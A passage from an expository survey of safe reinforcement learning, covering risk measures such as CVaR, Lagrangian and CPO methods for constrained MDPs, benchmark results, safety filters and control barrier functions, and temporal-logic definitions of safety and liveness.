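The last row of the table illustrates the weakness of VaR. At least 95% of the runs of the actor-critic policy with the chance limit cost no more than 2.3, so the policy met its limit, and an owner who checked only the limit would have approved it. But its costliest 5% of runs averaged 4.006, compared with 3.331 for the policy with no limit. Its average cost and standard deviation were also higher.

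The second problem was choosing advertisements for visitors to a website, using a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a large company's site. The program chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 steps and received a reward of 1 for each click. The limit required an average of at least 0.12 discounted clicks over the worst 5% of visitors. Without the limit, actor-critic averaged 0.581 clicks per visitor, and the worst 5% produced none. With the limit, the worst 5% averaged 0.137, but the overall average fell by more than half, to 0.253. The risk here is only financial, since nobody is harmed when a visitor doesn't click.

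Both experiments report the spread of returns for one finished policy per method. They do not show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training, which is the second kind of variance described at the start. This omission matters more for CVaR than for an average, because only about one run in 20 during training falls in the worst 5% and gives direct information about it. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 runs to train on the purchase problem and a million for the advertisements, and they suggest that future work sample bad outcomes more often.

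The same scarcity affects testing. The worst 5% of 10,000 runs is 500 runs, which is usually enough for a fair estimate of their average. But an accident that happens once in 100,000 runs would not appear in about nine out of ten such tests, and the measured CVaR would then be the same as if the accident could not happen.

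## What does a limit on average cost promise?

In a constrained MDP, the designer counts cost separately from reward and sets a limit $d$ on the total cost of an average run. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, follow Altman's standard treatment of 1999 and write the problem as

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

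A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it meets every limit. If the MDP is small and the planner knows its probabilities, linear programming finds the best feasible policy exactly. This is a large practical advantage over a limit on variance, which makes the corresponding problem NP-hard.

### The price of a cost

Suppose a robot faces the same choice over and over. The risky action earns 10 at a cost of 1, the safe action earns 4 at a cost of 0, and the average cost per choice may be at most 0.3. A robot that takes the risky action with probability $p$ earns $4 + 6p$ on average, at an average cost of $p$. The best policy within the limit therefore takes the risky action 30% of the time and earns 5.8 on average, compared with 4 for always choosing the safe action.

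Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 would let the robot earn 6.4, so each unit of permitted cost is worth 6. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. It turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a charge for cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) credits Altman with introducing this approach, which looks for the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ that makes the highest achievable $L$ as low as possible. In the example, the robot always takes the risky action when $\lambda$ is below 6, so $L$ is $10 - 0.7\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 6, it always takes the safe action, so $L$ is $4 + 0.3\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 6$, where $L$ is 5.8, which equals the best return under the limit.

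A learning agent does not know the right price in advance, so it adjusts the price after each round of training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)\big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Between adjustments, the agent updates its policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives $\lambda$ the lowest learning rate, so the policy has time to respond to each change.

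Suppose the price starts at 0 with $\eta = 0.1$, and the robot always chooses the best action at the current price. It takes the risky action in each of the first 86 rounds, at more than three times the permitted cost, while the price rises by 0.07 per round. After that, the price stays near 6, and the robot switches between all-risky and all-safe rounds. It takes the risky action in about 30% of these later rounds, so its long-run average cost meets the limit. But an engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a robot that either always takes the risk or never does.

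Most learning methods change the policy gradually, so it oscillates smoothly instead of jumping. Suppose $p$ changes at a rate proportional to $6 - \lambda$, and $\lambda$ at a rate proportional to $p - 0.3$. As long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1, these are the equations of a weight on a frictionless spring, so $p$ and $\lambda$ keep oscillating and never settle.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to such oscillations. The usual rule sets the penalty weight according to the sum of all past excesses over the limit, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues added a term for the current excess, which damps the oscillations, and another for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends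 the idea with a controller that also estimates unknown disturbances to the cost. This controller was tested only in simulation.

### Would a fixed penalty do as well?

Dropping the multiplier and subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost would not reliably produce the best policy, even with the right penalty, which is 6 in the example. With a penalty of 5, the risky action is worth 5 after the deduction and the safe one 4, so the robot always takes the risk. With a penalty of 7, the robot never takes it and earns 4 instead of 5.8. At exactly 6, the two actions are worth the same, so the penalized reward does not favor taking the risk 30% of the time over any other share.

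The example is unfavourable to fixed penalties because every choice is identical. Suppose instead that the robot passes 100 different places on each run, and that taking the risk adds 0.1 to its reward at one place, 0.2 at another, and so on up to 10.0, at a cost of 1 each time. If the limit is 30 per run, a penalty of 7.05 produces the best policy, in which the robot takes the risk only at the 30 places where it gains most. To set this penalty without the multiplier, the designer would have to know the gains beforehand.

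In other problems no fixed penalty works, even approximately. Suppose an agent has to commit to one of three routes. The first earns 4 at no cost, the second earns 5 at a cost of 0.3, and the third earns 10 at a cost of 1. Under a limit of 0.3, the second route is best. But it beats the first only if the penalty is below about 3.3, and it beats the third only if the penalty is above about 7.1, so no fixed penalty selects it. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over penalties in deep learning generally, gives a continuous example in which every penalty leads either to a violation or to far more caution than the limit requires.

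The agent could remove this gap by randomising between the zero-cost and highest-cost routes, which would earn it 5.8 on average. It would still face the tie at a price of 6.

A penalty on the excess alone can break the tie. The agent then maximises

$$J(\pi) - \rho\,\max\{0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\},$$

and in the example any weight $\rho$ above 6 makes the 30% policy the best one. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) proves a general version of this result, in which the weight has to exceed the largest of the optimal multipliers. The excess is a property of the average over all runs, however, so this is not a penalty that a designer can attach to the reward at each step.

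Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO* that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, usually gives the exact solution only as its weight goes to infinity. With the squared penalty, the robot in the example would take the risk with probability $0.3 + 3/\rho$, which is slightly too often at any finite weight $\rho$. Large weights also amplify the noise in the agent's estimates.

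Experiments confirm that a suitable penalty is hard to find. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) compared fixed penalties on five simulated control tasks. Penalties of 0.1 or less often led to higher rewards and more violations, while penalties of 1, 10 and 100 usually led to lower rewards and fewer violations. No single value suited every task. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* found that tasks with high returns needed larger penalties, and that the same penalties could ruin performance on tasks with low returns. Returns also grow during training, so a penalty that suits a trained agent may outweigh the rewards early on and teach the agent only to avoid cost.

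A limit is easier to set than a penalty because it does not depend on the scale of the reward. If the designer doubled every reward in the first example, the right penalty would rise from 6 to 12, but the limit would stay at 0.3. Whether some other reward could express the same goal is a broader question.

### Constrained policy optimisation

With the Lagrangian rule, a policy can exceed the limit for many rounds before the penalty is high enough to bring it back. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep every policy within the limit during training. They presented it as the first general-purpose method of its kind that could train neural networks with guarantees about keeping to the limit during training.

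It is hard to predict a new policy's cost before running it. The exact change in average cost depends on the states that the new policy will visit, but the agent only has data on the states that its current policy visits. CPO uses the current policy's states to estimate the change. The resulting error is small if the two policies are similar, so CPO keeps each update within a "trust region" of policies close to the current one.

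1. The agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ and records the states, rewards and costs.
2. It estimates each action's advantage, written $A$ for reward and $A_C$ for cost: how much more the action leads to than the policy's average behaviour in that state.
3. It looks for the nearby policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

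4. It solves a simplified version of this problem, with straight-line approximations of reward and cost, and shortens the step if the result fails a check.
5. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest.

The averages in the third step are taken over states from $\pi_k$ and actions from the new policy. $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region.

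Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that allows for the largest possible prediction error. If the first policy is feasible, this version keeps all later ones feasible, but its steps are too small to be practical. For the update with a trust region they proved a weaker bound:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With the common settings $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is about $1400\,\epsilon$. If a step can cost at most 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100, yet with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the bound is $d + 140$. It would then permit any policy at all. The bound explains why small steps help, but it does not certify that a particular robot is within its limit, especially since the program works with estimates and with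 the simplified problem in step 4.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) illustrates a drawback of step 5 with a tiny MDP. The agent can enter a second state, where one action incurs a cost and the other earns a reward at no cost. The best policy is to enter and take the cost-free action. But under a cost limit of zero, an agent that starts by choosing at random in both states never becomes more likely to enter, because it might then take the costly action. CPO lowers the cost partly by keeping the agent out of a state where it could have learned to act safely.

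### What an average leaves out

A policy satisfies an average-cost limit of 25 if half its runs have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 50. The high-cost runs may also be predictable. A robot that works equally often in two buildings can meet the limit even if it collides constantly in one and never in the other.

The objective does not discourage such concentration. Suppose the first robot makes 100 choices per run under a limit of 30. It can decide separately each time, taking the risk with probability 0.3, or decide once at the start of each run, with probability 0.3 of taking the risk every time and otherwise never taking it. Both policies have an average reward of 580 and an average cost of 30, so a constrained MDP ranks them equally. But the standard deviation of a run's cost is about 4.6 under the first policy and about 46 under the second, where every run costs either 0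 or 100.

Discounting also gives little weight to late harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at the first step adds 1 to the total, while a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.01. Benchmark results therefore usually give the undiscounted cost per run, which can differ from the quantity in the theorem.

### What happens in training

Much of the evidence comes from two related collections of simulated tasks. OpenAI released the first, Safety Gym, in 2019, with three robots and three kinds of task. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes it as one of the field's most popular public benchmarks. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended it as *Safety-Gymnasium* after developers stopped supporting one of its software components. In the Goal task, a robot earns reward for reaching a series of targets and incurs costs for entering hazardous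 areas or disturbing fragile vases. Other tasks impose a speed limit on a walking or swimming robot.

Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine of these tasks with the usual cost limit of 25. Their own method, CSPO, adds a temporary surcharge to the multiplier whenever the cost is too high:

$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max\{0,\,g\}}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

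where $g$ is the excess cost and $\nabla g$ describes how strongly it responds to small changes in the policy. The surcharge is large where the cost responds weakly and small where a strong push would overshoot. The designer sets $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to control how quickly the agent returns to the limit.

At the end of training, CSPO's typical cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method with an adjustable multiplier, exceeded the limit on four, although by less than 2 on three of them. CPO exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with a cost of 33.3 on the worst. CSPO's lower costs sometimes came with lower reward. On HalfCheetah, a running task, its reward was about 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while another method, FOCOPS, got about 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

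All the methods for which Belouadah and colleagues report recovery data broke the limit repeatedly during training. Each run had 500 epochs of 20,000 steps. On PointGoal, the average cost exceeded the limit in about 66 epochs with CSPO and 112 with PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to recover, and PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1. On Ant, another locomotion task, the counts were almost equal at 123 and 122, but CSPO recovered in 5.2 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 14. Some of these violations are unavoidable, since a policy whose true average is exactly at the limit of 25 will exceed it in roughly half of all epochs by chance. Others would be real collisions if the robot were learning outside a simulator.

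### What remains at the end of training

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit makes sense for battery use or wear, but not for events that must never happen, so they set the limit to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of zero implies that almost every run has zero cost. This is the only case in which a limit on the average also constrains individual runs.

A limit of zero causes problems for the older methods. The multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below the limit, and much of CPO's training goes to reducing cost alone. Wagner and colleagues' SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible near the current policy, 75% in their main tests. The rest of the update can improve the reward.

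The table gives results averaged over five training runs, each measured on the latest 50 episodes. The percentage is the share of episodes with no violation. The second number is the average return, counting episodes with a violation as 0.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 59%, −0.29 |
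| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 57%, 18 |

CPO often gets its high percentages because the robot does very little. In videos of Car Circle, where the task is to drive around a circle without crossing its boundaries, CPO's car moved back and forth near the centre. SB-TRPO achieved more on most tasks, but about a third of its episodes on the two Goal tasks included a violation.

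These results also show that a policy can meet a limit on average cost even when some episodes far exceed that limit. SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18, which would satisfy the usual limit of 25. Since 68% of episodes had zero cost, the other 32% must have averaged about 56. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on Car Circle was 22, also below 25, but the 14% of episodes with violations averaged about 157.

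When Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit to 15, CPO's share of violation-free episodes on Swimmer Velocity fell from 99% to 0.1%. CPO was still working as intended, because a cost limit of 15 allows the swimmer to break the speed limit a little on every run. On the harder navigation tasks, no method came close to perfect safety even with a cost limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding separate safeguards once the robot is in use.

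## How can a limit hold at every step?

A robot can meet a limit on average cost while some of its runs go far beyond it. To exclude such runs, the designer has to apply the limit to each run or each step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety limit, from limits on the average to limits that hold at each step with probability 1.

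### Forbidden states, chances and budgets

The designer can start by naming a set $U$ of unsafe states and limiting how often the agent enters them:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\in U]\Big]\le \xi,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An everyday case is a robot vacuum cleaner that must stay off the stairs. This is a limit on average cost, with a cost of 1 per visit, so it forbids the stairs outright only if $\xi = 0$.

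A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any visit at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t\in U \text{ for at least one } t\big]\le \xi.$$

With $\xi = 0.01$, a drone may touch a tree on at most one flight in 100, and a flight with fifty touches counts the same as a flight with one. The probability of at least one touch is hard to optimise because it is not a sum of contributions from each step. Wachi and colleagues report that most methods use approximations or extra assumptions. Ono and colleagues, for example, limited the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step.

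An almost-sure budget caps the total cost of each run, with no exceptions for bad luck:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\Big]=1.$$

An electric van with 60 kWh in its battery needs this kind of limit. If it used 60 kWh per trip on average, it would run out of charge on many trips. The agent can keep track of the remaining budget $\eta$, which starts at $\xi$ and changes after each step to

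$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for the smaller weight of later costs. The run stays within budget as long as $\eta$ never falls below zero, so an agent that includes $\eta$ in its state can become more careful as the budget runs down.

The last form applies to each step separately:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi_t\big]=1 \quad\text{for every } t.$$

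A speed limit works this way, and the limit $\xi_t$ can change along the road. Driving slowly for an hour does not make up for speeding later. A weaker version limits only the cost at each step averaged across runs. With a limit of 50 km/h, a car could satisfy this version by passing the same school at 20 km/h on half its runs and at 80 km/h on the other half.

Limits that hold almost surely usually reduce the reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out, because they rule out more policies.

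### Why a small chance per step adds up

Suppose a robot has a 0.0001 probability of a violation at each step. If the steps are independent, its chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.095,$$

or 9.5%. A robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. After 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the chance is 63%.

This result depends on the violations being independent. If one run in 10,000 violated the limit at every step and the other runs never did, the probability of a violation would be 0.0001 both per step and per run. The probability per run can never exceed the sum of the probabilities per step, which is 10% here. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of a violation in a run of 1,000 steps can therefore allow a probability of 0.00001 per step without knowing how the violations are related. That limit may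 be much stricter than necessary if the robot's violations tend to cluster.

### Checking each action before the robot takes it

A program can enforce a per-step limit by checking each action before the robot executes it. An action mask gives every forbidden action a probability of zero and rescales the rest. If a policy chooses left, right and wait with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rule forbids left, the mask raises right to 0.6 and wait to 0.4.

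A safety filter lets the policy propose any action and replaces the ones that would break a limit. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, built such a filter for agents that learn from both recorded and new experience. A rule $g(s,a)$ returns 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. The filter, which they call the Guardian, executes the permitted action nearest to the proposal $a$:

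$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a'\,:\,g(s,a')=1}\lVert a'-a\rVert^2.$$

The learner records the executed action rather than the one it proposed. It also ignores forbidden actions when estimating the value of later states, since it could otherwise overrate a state based on an action that the filter will always block.

For these estimates, however, the learner uses a mask, which can produce a different mix of actions from the filter. Suppose a policy proposes speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the rule forbids 3 m/s. The filter changes every 3 to a 2, so the robot drives at 2 m/s 80% of the time. With the mask, that figure would be 50%, because the mask removes the 3 m/s option and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1.

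Cai and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games, where the rules concern events such as losing a life. Removing the Guardian lowered the score in all six games of one comparison, for example from 124,632 to 102,264 in Crazy Climber. When they kept the Guardian but let the value estimates include forbidden actions, the scores in Breakout and Qbert were lower than with no Guardian. A filter can therefore harm learning if the learner's estimates do not account for it.

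In the game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with the Guardian and 4,156 with the best alternative. A filter that blocks every forbidden action should prevent all violations of its rule, so these results suggest that the rule did not cover everything that counted as a violation in the test. A "nearest" action also makes more sense for speeds than for the buttons of a game controller.

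### A control barrier function for a robot and a wall

A rule that forbids contact with a wall is not enough for a moving robot, because the last action before contact may come too late to prevent it. Control engineers address this with a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. They require

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -\alpha h,$$

so $h$ may shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

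For a robot that drives towards a wall, $h$ can be the distance $d$. If the robot's speed is $u$, the distance changes at the rate $-u$, and the condition becomes $-u \ge -\alpha d$, or

$$u\le \alpha d.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m away and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. If the policy proposes 3 m/s at 4 m, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s, but it leaves a proposal of 1.5 m/s unchanged.

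A robot that always drives at the highest permitted speed follows $d(t) = d_0 e^{-\alpha t}$. Starting from 4 m, it is about 1.5 m from the wall after two seconds and 3 cm after ten, but it never reaches the wall. A real filter acts every $\Delta t$ seconds, and between actions the distance falls to no less than $(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,d$. The robot still avoids the wall if $\alpha\Delta t \le 1$, which here requires a check at least every two seconds. A larger $\alpha$ permits a faster approach and later, harder braking. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the robot would have to slow to 0.4 m/s while still 4 m away.

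The filter needs the distance, the effect of each action on it, and bounds on the error in both. If the distance sensor can read up to 0.5 m too high, the filter has to subtract 0.5 m before it applies the rule. It also has to account for the obstacle's motion. If a person walks towards the robot at speed $v$, the condition becomes $u \le \alpha d - v$. At 4 m with $v = 1.5$ m/s, the robot may drive at most 0.5 m/s.

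A safety filter requires no information about the reward or how the policy works, so engineers can add the same filter to almost any learner. But a filter that checks one step at a time does not plan ahead. If a robot's goal is behind a wall, the filter will keep the robot from hitting the wall but won't help it find a way around.

### When no action is permitted

If the person in the last example comes within 2 m, the condition becomes $u \le -0.5$ m/s, so the robot has to back away. A robot that cannot reverse then has no permitted action. The formulas for the Guardian do not cover this case, because an empty set has no nearest action and rescaling the mask would mean dividing by zero.

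The designer therefore has to provide a fallback, such as full braking or the action that breaks the rule by the smallest margin. A fallback may reduce the harm, but the guarantee no longer holds.

A better remedy is to define the safe region so that every state in it has at least one permitted action. The wall rule assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. If it can only brake at $b$ metres per second squared, it needs a distance of $u^2/(2b)$ to stop, and a more suitable barrier function is

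$$h = d - \frac{u^2}{2b}.$$

With $b = 3$, a robot moving at 6 m/s needs 6 m to stop. If it is 4 m from the wall, the distance is still positive, but $h$ is −2 and the robot can't avoid a crash. As long as $h$ is at least zero and the wall stands still, full braking keeps $h$ from falling, so the robot always has a permitted action.

The simple rule can also leave a robot with no permitted action when it could still stop in time. At 20 m the rule allows 10 m/s, but following it from there requires braking at 5 m/s². A robot with $b = 3$ cannot brake that hard, although it could still stop within 17 m.

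Budgets require the same foresight. A van with 10 kWh left has enough energy for its next kilometre, but if the nearest charger is 15 kWh away, it is already too late to reach it. The safe region must therefore exclude states without enough energy to reach a charger. Shields, which are safety filters for temporal-logic rules, also require working out in advance which states leave a way to stay safe.

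### Safety during training and after convergence

A method is safe after convergence if the policy it settles on meets the limit. Safety during training is a stronger requirement, because the limit has to hold while the agent is still learning. The table lists example algorithms from Wachi and colleagues' overview, sorted by what their designers have proved.

| Limit | Safe during training and after | Safe only after convergence | Neither proved |
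|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | DOPE | CRPO, CVPO | CPO, PPO-Lagrangian |
| Joint chance constraint | CCDP | | |
| Almost-sure budget | | Sauté RL, Simmer RL | |
| Almost-sure limit per step | SafeMDP, SafeLayer, RL-CBF | | |

Of the ten listed methods for limits that must hold almost surely at every step, nine have a guarantee during training. Such a limit depends only on the current state and action, so an agent with a good enough model can check it before acting. Checking a new policy's average cost in advance is much harder.

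*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) calls an algorithm "anytime" if every policy it produces during training satisfies the constraints. The practical version of CPO is designed to do this but does not guarantee it. If the constraints apply to averages, as they do in that paper, individual runs can still include collisions even with an anytime algorithm.

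An agent can avoid the problem by training offline, from recorded data alone. It takes no actions while it learns, so it cannot cause an accident until someone deploys it.

### Learning on a real car

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep an agent safe while it learns by acting. It assumes a rough model of the system, a known bound on the model's error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound.

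Their algorithm draws $M$ possible models $f^1,\dots,f^M$ at random. After each episode, it trims them to fit the range that the new data support. It then chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy

$$J_C(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M,$$

where $\Delta$ is a margin for the difference between the real system and the closest sample. A second condition requires the run to pass through enough situations where the predictions are still uncertain. When no safe policy can meet that condition, the agent has little left to learn, so it stops exploring and keeps the best policy.

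With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit $d$ in every training episode. The proof requires at least one of the samples to be close to the real system, which can take many samples. If each sample had a 1% chance of being close enough, the agent would need 299 samples for a 95% chance that at least one is. With 30 samples, the chance would be only 26%.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their main simulations, in which the agent had to swing up a pendulum and balance a pole on a cart. The agent stayed within the limit in every episode over five repetitions of each task. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. These simulations drew new random variation at each step instead of keeping whole sampled models, so the theorem does not cover them.

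They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive round a pile of tyres. Training started from 25,000 transitions recorded with a safe but slow policy, and used five neural networks in place of the sampled models. The theorem does not apply to this version either. The limit applied to the energy lost in collisions and allowed light contact with the tyres. Over 75 episodes, repeated three times, the car stayed within the limit and earned more reward than its starting policy. A version that used only the average of the predictions lost more energy in collisions during training.

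### A barrier for the policy itself

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a rule much like the one for the wall to changes in a policy. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $g(\theta)$ for the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, which is negative if the policy is within it. At each update, the algorithm looks for the direction $v$ closest to the one that would improve the reward, subject to

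$$\nabla g(\theta)^\top v+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2\le -\alpha\, g(\theta).$$

The first term is the rate at which the excess would grow, and the right-hand side is $\alpha$ times the remaining margin. The closer a policy is to its limit, the more slowly it can move towards it. The $\beta$ term discourages large steps, because the gradient predicts their effects poorly. If no direction satisfies the condition, the algorithm reduces the excess regardless of the reward.

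The method can also handle chance constraints over a whole run. Because it estimates $g$ from sample runs, its guarantee allows for estimation error, and each update adds a small probability $\bar\delta$ that the guarantee fails. Over $K$ updates, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$. With 1,000 updates and a $\bar\delta$ of 0.0001, this lower bound is 90%.

Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between obstacles. While walking, for example, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground. They did all the training in simulation, with hundreds of millions of steps per task, then ran the policies on the real robots without further training.

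In simulation, they measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. This share was far lower for their method than for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, when both used the same reward. On the squatting task, their method was also safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty differed greatly between tasks. With their policy, the real drone stayed inside the arena and avoided obstacles that moved towards it.

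The experiments did not meet some of the theory's conditions, including the required number of sample runs. A direct limit on the probability of a violation tended to stall learning, so Mestres and colleagues limited the discounted number of unsafe steps instead. Without discounting, that limit would keep the humanoid's probability of a violation at or below their target of 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on that probability, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. The evidence that these policies are safe therefore comes from the simulations and hardware trials.

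## What can a temporal-logic specification express?

A limit that applies at every step can keep a warehouse robot out of an aisle altogether. The owner may instead want the robot to stay out until the control room clears the aisle, after which it may go in. This rule depends on the order of events, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as a tool for proving programs correct, including those, such as operating systems, that run without a planned end. His framework covers any system that changes in discrete steps, and one of his examples is a program that drives a robot.

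### The operators of linear temporal logic

An LTL formula describes a single run, treated as an infinite sequence of steps. If a run ends, its last state is assumed to repeat forever. At each step, every basic statement, such as "the robot is in the aisle", is either true or false. Formulas combine these statements with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if... then" (→), and with operators that refer to later steps.

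| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ (next) | $\varphi$ is true at the next step | $\text{horn} \to \mathsf{X}\,\text{stopped}$: if the horn sounds now, the robot is standing still one step later |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{delivered}$: the robot delivers its load sooner or later |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$: the robot never collides |
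| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ (until) | $\psi$ is true now or later, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that | $\text{docked}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{job}$: the robot stays at its dock until a job arrives, and a job does arrive |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$ (weak until) | the same, except that $\psi$ may never become true if $\varphi$ is true forever | $\neg\text{aisle}\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{clear}$: the robot stays out of the aisle unless clearance has arrived |

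Pnueli's version had only "eventually" and "always". *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980) added "until". A designer can define both earlier operators from it, because $\mathsf{F}\,\psi$ is the same as $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$, and $\mathsf{G}\,\psi$ is the same as $\neg\mathsf{F}\,\neg\psi$. The weak form of "until" suits rules that one event must not come before another. In *Proving Precedence Properties*, Manna and Pnueli called this form "unless" and based their proof method for such rules on it.

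Most useful rules nest the operators. "Every alarm is eventually answered" becomes $\mathsf{G}(\text{alarm} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{answered})$. The order of nesting changes the meaning. $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{docked}$ means the robot keeps coming back to its dock, while $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{docked}$ means that from some step on it stays there.

An LTL formula describes only what happens on a run, so it cannot express what could have happened instead. For example, LTL cannot express "the robot can always get back to its dock", because a robot that never returns may still have had a way back at every step, and its run contains no record of that. LTL therefore cannot express the definition of safety as reversibility that Moldovan and Abbeel used. LTL also has no probabilities, so a designer has to specify separately whether every run must satisfy the formula or only a given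 share of runs.

### Safety and liveness as technical terms

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided what a programmer has to prove into two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His main example of safety involved two programs that share a buffer with room for $b$ messages. One must never add a message to a full buffer, and the other must never take one from an empty buffer.

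Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned these descriptions into definitions that don't depend on the wording of a rule. They treat a property $P$ as the set of all runs that obey it. Write $\sigma|_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$, and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a beginning that no continuation can repair:

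$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma|_i\,\beta \notin P.$$

If the robot is in the aisle at step 40 and no clearance has arrived, the first 40 steps are a finite witness to the violation, because they prove that the robot broke the rule whatever it does next.

A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has a continuation that obeys it:

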